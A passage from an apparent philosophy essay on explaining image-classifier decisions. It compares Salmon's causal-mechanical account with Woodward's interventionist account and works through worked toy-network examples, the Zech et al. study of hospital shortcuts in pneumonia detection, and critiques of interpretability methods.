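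Salmon himself had used irrelevance as an argument against Hempel. In his 1971 example, a man named John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Since no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, the pills seem to count as an explanation under Hempel's deductive-nomological account. Henry Kyburg gave a similar example, in which table salt dissolves in water after someone casts a dissolving spell on it.

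A causal account doesn't exclude such cases, although Salmon hoped it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pills dissolve in Jones's body, their ingredients enter his blood, and his body breaks them down, all of which are real processes and interactions. Hitchcock adds that touching the salt with a wand while casting the spell is a real interaction too. An accurate causal history of Jones's year could therefore include the pills.

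Woodward had raised a related problem in 1989. A description of the actual history leaves out whether other possible histories would have had a similar outcome. Suppose a gas expands into a larger container and settles at a certain pressure. Even if someone could trace the path of every molecule, they wouldn't learn from this that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. The gas's history includes exact values that could have been different, rather than a feature that made no difference, as in the chalk example.

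Salmon's later conserved-quantity definition doesn't pick out the relevant features either. The cue ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and electric charge, all conserved, but Hitchcock counts only the linear momentum as relevant to where the eight ball ended up. The definition excludes the blue colour because colour isn't a conserved quantity, but it excludes many relevant features for the same reason. Having taken birth control pills can explain why a woman didn't become pregnant, but it isn't a conserved quantity. Neither is the contrast between the dark and bright parts of an image.

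### Salmon's concession

In his 1997 reply, Salmon called the criticism sound. He compared his account to a map of a telephone network, which shows the lines and how they connect but nothing about the messages.

He still thought such a map could exclude some irrelevant factors. In an example from Ellis Crasnow, a businesswoman usually takes the 8:00 bus and makes instant coffee at the office. On days when she takes the 7:00 bus, she finds fresh coffee and a visiting colleague. The common cause of the coffee and the colleague's arrival is an appointment her secretary made the day before. Statistically, the early bus also looks like a common cause, but no process leads from her boarding it to someone brewing the coffee. A trace of a neural network can exclude factors in the same way. If the software crops a lettered marker out of a mammogram before the first layer, the trace shows that the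 marker's pixels had no part in the rating.

Salmon gave two answers to the example of Jones. Statistically, the pills are irrelevant, since men avoid pregnancy equally well without them. In terms of processes, pregnancy requires a sperm and an egg to unite, which can't happen in Jones's body because he has no ovaries or uterus. The second answer explains why Jones isn't pregnant, but it doesn't by itself show that the pills contributed nothing. To show that, we need to know that he wouldn't have become pregnant without them, and a history of what actually happened doesn't include this.

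Salmon therefore revised his account. Statistical relevance without a connecting process doesn't explain, he wrote, and "connecting causal processes, in the absence of statistical relevance relations, also lack explanatory import". He admitted that he had neglected the second half of this. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B, given background conditions A, if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A and not C)

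When a baseball breaks a window, the players' shouts may reach the glass at the same moment. We can leave the shouts out of the explanation because windows rarely break when only shouts reach them.

The revision also readmits some counterfactuals. If B never happens under conditions A without C, we can say that B wouldn't have happened this time without C. Salmon accepted such statements as a limiting case of statistical relevance, which researchers can often test with controlled experiments. He still rejected counterfactuals that rest on intuitions about which possible worlds are closest to ours.

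Erasmus and colleagues hold that irrelevant additions may make an explanation worse but don't stop it from being one. If someone explains why salt dissolves and adds that a witch has hexed it, the original explanation still stands. They also say that the complexity of an accurate network isn't irrelevant in the way the hex is. They could argue that a trace, too, contains everything relevant, along with irrelevant details. But Salmon's revised account requires an explanation to give the relevance relations, and a list that merely includes the relevant factors doesn't give them. By that standard, a trace alone is not yet a causal explanation of the class, even a poor one.

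Defenders of the causal-mechanical account could fall back on Salmon's 1984 book, but it helps them less than it might seem. In it, Salmon described explanation as having two levels, with statistical relevance at the lower level and processes and interactions above it. Hitchcock found it unclear whether the lower level was part of the explanation or only evidence for the causal claims.

It is debatable whether the revised account is still causal-mechanical. One reason to think so is that it still uses physical processes to determine what belongs in an explanation. Suppose a stray bullet breaks a window just before a well-hit baseball would have. The ball isn't part of the explanation because it never touched the glass. Hitchcock himself had suggested a similar combination, in which probabilities and physical connections together make up the relation of relevance.

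The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether the combination works. Salmon never developed it in detail, and the same statistical relations are often compatible with several causal structures. Adding processes may not settle which structure is right, because a process can connect a property to an outcome without the property being relevant, as with the chalk.

"Causal-mechanical" therefore describes at best half of the revised account, in which processes limit where the relevant features can be and dependence determines which features they are. In an image classifier, tracing processes excludes very little, because every pixel that enters the network normally has some path to the output. The account therefore relies almost entirely on dependence to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

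### Brightness and contrast

In the small network, it is easy to find a feature that goes through the whole convolutional layer and makes no difference. Add 0.5 to every pixel of the image with the vertical edge, so that each row changes from 0, 1, 1 to 0.5, 1.5, 1.5. The top left sum for filter V was 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and is now

(−1×0.5) + (1×1.5) + (−1×0.5) + (1×1.5) = 2

All four products have changed, but their sum hasn't. The same happens at the other positions and for filter H. All 32 products in the convolutions change, but both feature maps and every later value stay the same.

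Brightening only the dark strip, so that each row is 0.5, 1, 1, reduces the contrast. This changes only eight products, but it lowers the probability.

| Each row of the image | Products that change | Averages of V and H | Probability of "vertical edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 (original) | – | 1 and 0 | 0.953 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 (brighter) | 32 of 32 | 1 and 0 | 0.953 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 (less contrast) | 8 of 32 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.818 |

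Neither the trace for the original image nor the trace for the brighter image shows on its own that contrast matters and overall brightness doesn't. Comparing the two shows that this much extra brightness made no difference, but it can't show whether contrast does, because both images have the same contrast. Readers need the third row of the table to see that contrast matters.

A defender of the trace might point out that it contains the weights, which are enough to work out the effect of brightness. Adding an amount b to every pixel changes each sum as follows:

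new sum = old sum + b × (sum of the filter's weights)

The weights in filters V and H each sum to 0, so brightness makes no difference for any value of b. This is a much better explanation than either trace. It covers every value of b, including images the network never received, whereas each trace covers one run. It is the kind of explanation called for by Woodward, whose work Hitchcock cites as a more promising approach to relevance.

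The result also depends on the particular weights. If the top right weight of filter V is 2 instead of 1, the filter's weights add up to 1, and adding 0.5 to every pixel raises the V average from 2 to 2.5. This raises the probability of "vertical edge" from 0.998 to 0.999, so brightness is now relevant, though its effect is small. A trace of this network has the same 17 steps as before, and its layout doesn't show that brightness has become relevant.

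Statistical relevance doesn't always identify the right feature either. Suppose a test set has 100 images. Fifty show the vertical edge with 0.5 added to every pixel, and fifty show a horizontal edge, dark above and bright below, with nothing added. The small network classifies them all correctly. The probability of the output "vertical edge" is 1 for the images with added brightness and 0 for the others, so the added brightness is statistically relevant to the output. A chain of operations also connects the added brightness to the output, because the extra 0.5 enters every product. The added brightness therefore seems to meet both of Salmon's requirements, although it made no difference to any of the 100 outputs.

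Salmon handles cases like this by requiring statistical relevance to hold within a homogeneous class, one in which no other relevant factor varies. Here the direction of the edge varies along with the brightness, so we should compare images whose edges run in the same direction. But the test set has no vertical edge without the added brightness, so its 100 outputs can't show which feature made the difference, and someone has to run the network on a new image.

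### Pneumonia and the hospital

In medical images, a disease often goes together with the place where the patient had the scan. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

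The team trained convolutional networks on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both, and set aside the test patients from the start. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It did better on the mixture than on either part because recognising the hospital raises the AUC on the mixture. At the rates above, about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every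 NIH image gets all of these pairs right without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested such a program, and its AUC was 0.861.

This doesn't prove that the network used the hospital, because the two groups of patients also differed in other ways. The team therefore built five training sets in which they controlled the rate of pneumonia. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall rate of 5%.

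| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the networks did about equally well on new X-rays from those hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana. As the two pneumonia rates diverged, the networks' scores rose on new X-rays from the training hospitals but fell on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia whenever that helped. The fall in the Indiana scores is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

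To find out how a network could recognise a hospital, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Maps of the regions that contributed most to its answers highlighted the corners of the images, including a metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token wasn't essential. The team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of the 49 were each enough alone to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

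The evidence about the token comes from the network that identifies hospitals. It shows that the images contain information about the hospital and that a network can learn to use it, but not that the pneumonia networks used the token. They may have relied on other traces of the hospital, such as how its equipment processed or compressed the images.

A trace of one pneumonia score would not have revealed any of this. In Salmon's terms, the X-rays that the metal token blocked are as much a part of the causal history as those that passed through the lungs. The chalk made no difference to the eight ball, but the hospital did affect the pneumonia scores, even though it isn't a sign of disease in the patient's lungs. So a trace doesn't show that an irrelevant feature is irrelevant, and it doesn't show a doctor when a feature affected the score but shouldn't have.

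Looking at the images can also fail. Another network in the study learned to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The team later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so air appeared white. The inversion affected the whole picture, but the team did not notice it until they reviewed the images by hand.

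Similar problems appeared in networks for detecting COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another hospital system. The researchers expected fewer problems when the training images came from a single region, but performance again dropped on outside images. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also found high accuracy on sources seen in training and poor accuracy on others. They attribute this to features such as differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

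A drop in performance at a new hospital is weaker evidence than the results from Zech and colleagues' controlled training sets, because patients and labelling practices also differ between hospitals. These studies tested particular networks, so we can't infer from them what share of medical classifiers have this problem. Developers often miss the problem because they test a network on images from the same population as its training images, according to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024).

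### Questions a trace answers

How useful a trace is depends on the question. The table covers the main questions that someone might ask about a single classification.

| Question | Does a trace answer it? | What else the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| How did this output come about? | Yes | – |
| At which step did two runs begin to differ? | Yes, if there is a trace of each | – |
| Which features of the image made the difference? | No | What happens when those features change |
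| Why this class rather than that one? | In part | What would have reversed the order of the two scores |
| Why does the network have these weights? | No | The training procedure and the training images |
| Is the output correct? | No | The facts about the patient or object in the image |

The answer to "why this class rather than that one?" can depend on which other class is meant. Suppose the small network has a third class, "no edge", with a fixed score of 1. The original image scores 2 for "vertical edge" and −1 for "horizontal edge". If the dark strip on the left is brightened to 0.6, those scores become 0.8 and −0.4, so the network classifies the image as "no edge". Brightening the strip up to the level of the other pixels never gives "horizontal edge" the highest score.

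So the network chose "vertical edge" rather than "no edge" because the contrast was high enough. It chose "vertical edge" rather than "horizontal edge" because the V average was higher than the H average. This follows from the scores, since

(2V − H) − (2H − V) = 3 × (V − H)

The same trace underlies the explanations of why a network chose one class over a second and over a third. It contains all the scores, but it doesn't show which facts belong to which explanation. For a mammogram, a doctor may want to know why the network chose "heterogeneously dense" rather than "scattered areas of density", because the boundary between dense and not dense lies between these two categories. The features that put the image above that boundary may not be the ones that kept it below "extremely dense".

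A trace of ResNet-18 also leaves a different kind of gap, because it takes more than 11 million weights as given. These weights are free parameters, numbers that a theory doesn't determine and that someone has to fill in to fit the data. Woodward points out that scientists dislike theories with many free parameters, and he thinks a good explanation should leave less that seems arbitrary.

A defender of Salmon could extend the trace back through training, which is also a series of physical events, to show how each weight reached its final value. But this would raise the problem of relevance again, because the extended trace would include every training image and would not show which ones mattered. Zech and colleagues explained why their networks came to rely on the hospital by changing the rates of pneumonia and retraining, not by following the weights through one training run.

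Whether an output is correct depends on facts outside the computer. A trace has the same number of steps whether the answer is right or wrong, and every step can be free of errors in both cases. The label people use to check the answer may also be doubtful. At Mount Sinai, a program labelled X-rays by reading the radiologists' reports, and it counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

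A network can also classify an image correctly because of the wrong feature. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes often appear in the NIH images labelled as showing the condition. A network could learn to detect the tube and still score well at many hospitals, since the treatment is common everywhere. But it might miss a collapsed lung in emergency department patients who don't have a tube yet.

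## Adding interventions: experiments on image classifiers

A network that responds to chest tubes and one that responds to collapsed lungs could give the same answers on an entire test set. To find out which they have, developers can edit the tube out of an X-ray and run the network again. James Woodward builds his account of causation around experiments like this.

### Woodward's account

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives Woodward's criterion that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. Randomised trials are a standard example, because chance, rather than the patients' characteristics, decides who gets the drug.

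To explain why E has the value it has, one needs a true generalisation about how E depends on C, together with the actual value of C, from which E then follows. The generalisation must also show how E would differ if C had other values. Woodward calls this answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For the small network, one line is enough:

probability of "vertical edge" = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × (V − H)))

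This follows because the last layer's two scores differ by 3 × (V − H), and softmax with two classes depends only on that difference. The actual averages, V = 1 and H = 0, give 0.953. Unlike the 17-step trace, the formula also covers every other pair of averages.

Requiring an explanation to answer what-if questions excludes irrelevant features. In the encyclopedia's example, the electric field around a long charged wire depends on the charge density and the distance from the wire. The wire's colour doesn't belong in the explanation because changing it wouldn't change the field. John Jones's birth control pills are irrelevant for the same reason. So is extra brightness in the small network, because adding 0.5 to every pixel doesn't change V or H.

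Generalisations also differ in the range of interventions over which they hold, which Woodward calls their invariance. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring correctly until someone stretches the spring so far that it breaks. If each row of the small network's image is x, 1, 1, then V = 1 − x as long as x is at most 1. Above that, the left strip is brighter than the rest, and ReLU keeps V at 0.

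### The dispute over using it

Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's account aside because they think it makes the pragmatic demand that explanations be "deeper or more satisfying" than the older accounts require. They instead treat counterfactual information as part of interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

This is not a good reason to set the account aside. If V had been 0.5, the probability would have been 0.818, regardless of the interests of the person asking. That person chooses which what-if question to ask, just as they choose which mammogram to trace. An experiment can also produce a fact that the original trace doesn't contain, so it does more than clarify the trace.

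Páez rejects their reason on different grounds. He thinks it rests on their thesis that complexity never makes anything less explainable, which he considers false for deep networks. He finds a counterfactual account more natural because it doesn't need physical laws, mechanisms or processes. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* cites accounts by Buijsman (2022) and by Watson and Floridi (2021) that already apply Woodward's framework to machine learning. The question of whether a change to an abstract function would count as causal is part of the earlier dispute about hardware, but in practice the experimenter overwrites a number in a running computer.

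Páez nevertheless criticizes current counterfactual methods. Small changes to an input can drastically change their explanations. They also need a measure of how close two inputs are, and no principle determines which measure to use. Many vary one input variable while keeping the others fixed, as if the variables were not causally connected. His most basic objection is that these methods show people how to change an output but don't explain why it changes.

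These criticisms apply mainly to methods that change only the input. Páez holds that a proper counterfactual needs either laws or a fully specified causal model. Nobody has such a model of how the rest of a mammogram would look if the tissue were less dense. But researchers do have such a model of the network itself. Stanford AI Lab describes networks as closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relationships between components can be known exactly. A researcher who changes a value inside a network can also see which later steps carry the change to the output, and those steps are at least part of why the output changes.

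### Removing, replacing and following a path

The simplest experiment inside a network is ablation, which means setting the output of a node or a whole filter to zero and letting the later steps run as usual. For the vertical edge, the V map after ReLU is 2, 0, 2, 0. Setting the top left 2 to 0 lowers the average from 1 to 0.5 and the probability of "vertical edge" from 0.953 to 0.818.

Researchers can also replace a node's value with the value it had for a different image, instead of with zero. Suppose the other image has a horizontal edge, with a dark top row and two bright rows below. Its averages are V = 0 and H = 1. The researcher runs the network on the vertical-edge image again, but replaces its H average with the 1 from the horizontal-edge image.

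A path intervention is even narrower. The V average affects both scores through separate weights, and changing only one of those weights shows how much of the average's effect goes through the corresponding score.

| Intervention on the run with the vertical edge | Scores, vertical and horizontal | Probability of "vertical edge" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and −1 | 0.953 |
| Top left V value set to 0 | 1 and −0.5 | 0.818 |
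| All of filter V's outputs set to 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| All of filter H's outputs set to 0 | 2 and −1 | 0.953 |
| H average replaced with 1 from the other image | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| V's weight in the "vertical edge" score set to 0 | 0 and −1 | 0.731 |
| V's weight in the "horizontal edge" score set to 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.881 |

The gap between the scores is 3 in the original run. Cutting V's path to the "vertical edge" score reduces the gap by 2, and cutting its path to the "horizontal edge" score reduces it by 1. So two thirds of V's effect on the gap comes from raising the winning score and one third from lowering the other. This split is exact because the last layer only multiplies and adds. In earlier layers, ReLU can make the effect of two cuts together differ from the sum of their separate effects.

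Ablation does not reveal that the class depends on filter H staying inactive, because H's outputs are already 0 and removing it changes nothing. Replacing H's outputs with those from another image does reveal this dependence.

The size of an effect also depends on the replacement value. The top left V value averages 1 over the two images. Replacing it with this average instead of 0 lowers the probability only to 0.905, so the same node looks about a third as important. Both results are correct because they measure the effects of different changes, but reporting an effect of 0.135 is incomplete without saying that the value was replaced with 0.

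Replacement values come from real runs, but using them can create combinations that never occur in a real run. With pixels between 0 and 1, no image gives V = 1 and H = 1 together. A V average of 1 requires the top two pixels of some column to be fully bright, while an H average of 1 requires at least one of the top two pixels in every column to be fully dark. The 0.5 in the table therefore describes how the last layer responds to a state that no permitted image can produce.

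Editing the image has a similar problem. Darkening the top row, for example, has most of its effect through filter H, which responds to the new horizontal edge. By Woodward's standard, darkening the row is therefore a poor intervention on the presence of the vertical edge there, although it is a clean intervention on the row's brightness. Blacking out a metal token in an X-ray could likewise affect the score by adding a sharp-edged black square.

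### From single units to paths in image classifiers

Much early work on the insides of image classifiers didn't use interventions. It suggested that individual units encode visual attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge" (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). Chris Olah and colleagues went further in 2020, arguing from their work on InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that networks consist of understandable features, which the weights connect into circuits. A circuit in this sense is a section of the operation trace, along with a description of what each part of it responds to.

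Olah and colleagues also found units that respond to several unrelated things. This complicates ablation, because removing such a unit removes all its contributions at once. Many researchers now expect features to be spread over several units, like the patterns Melander and Alaoui found.

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, used path interventions to find the parts of a classifier that matter for a given class. They tested LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and four larger ones trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-18. Their method treats each filter's feature map as one node and works backwards from the output:

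1. Choose a class and a set of images that belong to it.
2. In the last hidden layer, take one node at a time and set the weight from that node to the class's score to zero. Record how much the score changes for each image, before softmax.
3. Test whether the average change differs from zero at the 5% level. If the score drops significantly, the node is critical for the class. If it rises significantly, the node is harmful.
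4. Move back one layer and repeat, changing only the weights that lead to the critical nodes already found.

The result is a graph of critical nodes and the connections between them. In one example, the graph explained an error by ResNet-18, which classified a photograph of a white wolf as a malamute, a kind of sled dog. The graph's top two nodes highlighted the wolf's head and body, whereas the maps from other methods were noisy or missed the animal.

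To check the graphs, Ahmad and colleagues ranked the critical nodes for ten ImageNet classes by their effects and masked (switched off) the top ones. Accuracy on the class fell sharply in all four large networks before they had masked 20% of the critical nodes. Masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of a network's nodes on average. This is good evidence that the method finds nodes the network relies on to recognize a class. A comparison with masking equally many random nodes would make the evidence stronger, but the main paper doesn't report one.

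They also repeated the search 1,000 times, weakening the weights by varying amounts instead of setting them to zero. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes turned up in every run. This agreement is expected in the last layer, where a weight's effect on the score is exactly proportional to how much one reduces it. Halving V's weight in the "vertical edge" score lowers that score by 1, and removing the weight lowers it by 2. If the effect halves for every image, its average and its spread both halve, and the significance test gives the same result. Apart from the effects of tiny random differences in the weakening, the runs could have disagreed only in earlier layers.

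Two further tests compared the method with seven or eight existing ways of marking the important regions of an image. When the team added noise to the images, the maps from the causal graphs changed the least. They then covered the regions each method ranked highest and measured how far the class's probability fell. The causal method did as well as or better than the others on two datasets of small images, but on ImageNet all the methods were comparable. Its advantage is therefore clearer in stability under noise than in finding relevant regions.

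A part of the network that is "harmful" for one class may help the network recognize another. In the small network, H's weight in the "vertical edge" score is −1, so removing the path from H to that score can only raise it. A search over images with vertical edges, some of them with a little horizontal contrast, would therefore mark this path as harmful. But without it, the network would answer "vertical edge" for any image whose V average is more than two thirds of its H average, including many that it now classifies as "horizontal edge". Ahmad and colleagues propose switching off harmful nodes to repair a network without retraining, and they report better predictions for the class in question. Anyone who does this should also check the other classes.

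Their method also mainly explains classes rather than individual images. Removing a node can lower the average score for "malamute" even if the node contributed nothing to the classification of a particular photograph. To explain why an image received its class, the researcher has to run the intervention on that image.

### Causal abstraction

Removing parts one at a time gives a list of effects, but researchers usually want a short description of how the network reaches its answer. They can check such a description with the same test that Geiger and colleagues use to decide whether a computer runs a network. Here the network is the detailed model, and a description that passes the test is called a causal abstraction of the network.

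Stanford AI Lab illustrates interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum would be 4, and for 4, 5, 6 it would be 9. If 9 replaces 4 in the first calculation, the answer should be 9 + 5 = 14. To test this, the researcher picks the part of the network that seems to hold the intermediate sum, copies its value from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network outputs 14.

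Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the description's prediction. It can expose an error that ordinary testing misses. Consider two descriptions of the small network:

- **Comparison.** The network answers "vertical edge" if V is greater than H, and otherwise "horizontal edge".
- **V alone.** The network answers "vertical edge" if V is greater than 0, and otherwise "horizontal edge".

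Suppose two images have vertical edges, with V averages of 1 and 0.6, and two others have horizontal edges, with H averages of 0.8 and 0.4. Both descriptions predict all four outputs correctly. Their predictions differ when we insert the H averages from the horizontal-edge images into the runs on the vertical-edge images.

| V average | H average from the other run | Network's output | Comparison predicts | V alone predicts |
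|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | vertical | vertical | vertical |
| 1 | 0.4 | vertical | vertical | vertical |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | horizontal | horizontal | vertical |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | vertical | vertical | vertical |

The comparison description scores 100% and "V alone" scores 75%. The 75% depends partly on the images. With only the stronger vertical edge, both descriptions would score 100%, and with a weaker one, "V alone" would do worse. An accuracy of this kind therefore means little without the list of interventions used to measure it.

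Stanford AI Lab reports that networks can classify every test example correctly and still score below 100% on interchange interventions. Such a network has found a different solution from the one in the description. Developers can also train a network to give the right answers under interchange interventions, so that it fits a chosen description. This training changes the network, so it can't explain a classification the network made beforehand.

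To test a description, researchers need to know where in the network to look. The intermediate sum might be in one node or spread over several, and a big network has an enormous number of possible places. Researchers narrow the search with methods that need less computation, such as training a small model to predict the intermediate value from a layer's activations. If none of the places they try fits, the description may be wrong, or they may have looked in the wrong places.

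### More than one description that fits

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that only one description fits. Suppose the adding network has three hidden nodes, each of which copies one input, and an output node that adds them all. Someone who thinks the network first adds the first two numbers can treat the first two nodes together as holding that sum. Copying both from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5 gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as predicted. Someone who thinks it first adds the last two numbers can copy the last two nodes instead, which gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, also as predicted. Although no single node holds either sum, both descriptions pass for all inputs, and they differ on which sum the network computes first.

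One could exclude both by requiring a single node to hold each intermediate value, but that would be too strict for networks that spread features over many units. The result therefore depends partly on a rule about where values may be held, and the experiment doesn't determine that rule.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, regard this as the underlying fault in much of the field. They say the explanations are often not identifiable, meaning that the available observations fit more than one. They cite exhaustive searches of toy networks that found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, both when researchers located a circuit and then interpreted it and when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network.

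Redundancy causes a related problem. Suppose the small network takes the maximum of each map instead of the average. If the V map is 2, 0, 2, 0, removing either 2 leaves the maximum at 2, so the probability stays at 0.998. Removing both lowers it to 0.5. A researcher who removes one value at a time would conclude that neither matters. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar "hydra effect", in which removing components identified as causally important failed to change a model's behaviour because other pathways took over.

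Woodward's account can handle such a case in principle, because it allows interventions on both values at once. But there are too many pairs to test them all. ResNet-18's convolutional layers compute about 2.3 million sums per image, which makes about 2.6 trillion pairs.

Williams and colleagues, writing some months before Méloux and colleagues, allow for more than one description of a network because they reject the assumption that it has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers with different aims should likewise judge descriptions of a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

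This works well when the descriptions are compatible. A circuit of filters and a rule that compares V with H can both describe the small network correctly, at different levels of detail. It doesn't help with the two accounts of the adding network, because they contradict each other about the same step. For that network, it is sensible to conclude only that the output depends on all three inputs by addition. The experiments don't show that the network adds any two of them first.

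### Dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a network that processes text. They gave it random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier that used the activations also predicted whether the review was positive with better than chance accuracy, although the network had not been trained.

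That demonstration uses correlations, so it isn't direct evidence against interventions. Méloux and colleagues base their criticism of interventions on other people's findings. Some show that results change with small choices in the experimental design, such as the replacement values discussed above. Another is a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. Much of this evidence comes from language models and toy networks, so it is uncertain how often these problems occur in image classifiers.

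The multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study does apply to the search by Ahmad and colleagues. ResNet-18's last convolutional layer has 512 filters. If none of them had any effect on a class, testing each at the 5% level would still select about 26 by chance. The main paper describes no correction for this. The masking experiment shows that the highest-ranked nodes weren't selected by chance, but those near the bottom of the list could have been.

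Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, and keeping only findings that differ clearly from the copy's results. On classifiers like the one above, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this check "a very low bar", and want researchers to also treat explanations as statistical estimates, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. The check would be easy to run on an image classifier, since anyone with ResNet-18 can also run an untrained copy.

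A result from a random network can still be true, however. If setting a value in it to 0 changes the output, the output depended on that value. The mistake is to claim more, for example that the network has learned to recognise a feature. For one image and one network, the effect of an intervention is exact, apart from rounding, and anyone can repeat it. Researchers introduce uncertainty when they generalise to other images, choose a replacement value, or name a node.

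Claims often go further than the experiment behind them. The table gives some examples from the small network.

| Result | Supports | Doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the top left V value to 0 lowers the probability to 0.818 | This value raised the probability for this image | Filter V detects vertical edges in general |
| Setting filter H to 0 changes nothing | H's own output added nothing to the scores | H is irrelevant to the class |
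| Setting the H average to 1 gives a tie | The last layer would respond to H | Some image would produce this tie |
| The comparison description passes all four tests | It fits the network under these changes | No other description fits |

The claim about filter V is false, since V gives no output for the mirror image of the edge. Ahmad and colleagues similarly go beyond their evidence when they describe the graphs in their abstract as expressing "the actual causes underlying its performance". They measured only the average effect of weakening certain connections, over images of one class.

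### Relevance and the trace

Interventions are a good way to find the relevance relations that Salmon's revised account requires, because the experimenter can run the network with and without a factor while keeping everything else the same. In the test set where every vertical edge had extra brightness, the outputs alone couldn't separate the effect of brightness from that of direction. Without the extra brightness, the network still classifies all fifty edges as "vertical edge", so the extra brightness was irrelevant. Because the weights are fixed, each probability compared is either 0 or 1, a limiting case that Salmon allowed.

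The right intervention depends on what is being explained. Zech and colleagues changed the training sets to explain why their networks came to rely on the hospital, but explaining one patient's score would require changing that patient's X-ray or the values it produced in the network.

The trace is still useful once interventions are added. In the version of the small network that takes the maximum, brightening the top middle pixel from 1 to 2 makes the V map 3, 0, 2, 0. The 3 goes through to the scores, and the network classifies the image as "vertical edge". If someone removes the 3, the 2 goes through instead and the class stays the same. The class therefore doesn't depend on the 3, even though the trace shows that the 3 reached the scores. The 3 is like the bullet that breaks a window just before the baseball would have. Salmon's requirement of a connecting process distinguishes the 3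 from the 2, which can't be done just by removing one value and checking whether the class changes.

Michael Strevens identifies the relevant features without counterfactuals, using what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the kairetic account. It starts with a full set of physical causes, which can be of the conserved-quantity kind, then removes or weakens every premise that isn't needed to derive the outcome, as long as the derivation still follows the causal order. For the small network, this reduces the long list of products and sums to "the V average was greater than the H average". The explanation omits the exact brightness of the pixels because the class can be derived without it.

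A defender of the causal-mechanical description might prefer Strevens's account, because it starts from the trace. But Strevens also requires that the physical ways of making the shortened premises true be similar in physical terms. The digital, analogue and optical machines that could run the small network probably don't meet this requirement. He allows explanations that take physical details for granted, though he counts them as less deep until someone fills the details in. Woodward's criterion has no such requirement, so the one-line formula can explain the output on all three machines, provided that changes to V and H have the same effects on each.

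Either result would still be incomplete for a doctor if it named only filters. A doctor who learned that a density rating depended on filter 25 in the last block would not know which part of the breast mattered. To find out, someone would also have to change the image and observe how filter 25 responds.

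## Size, explanation and understanding

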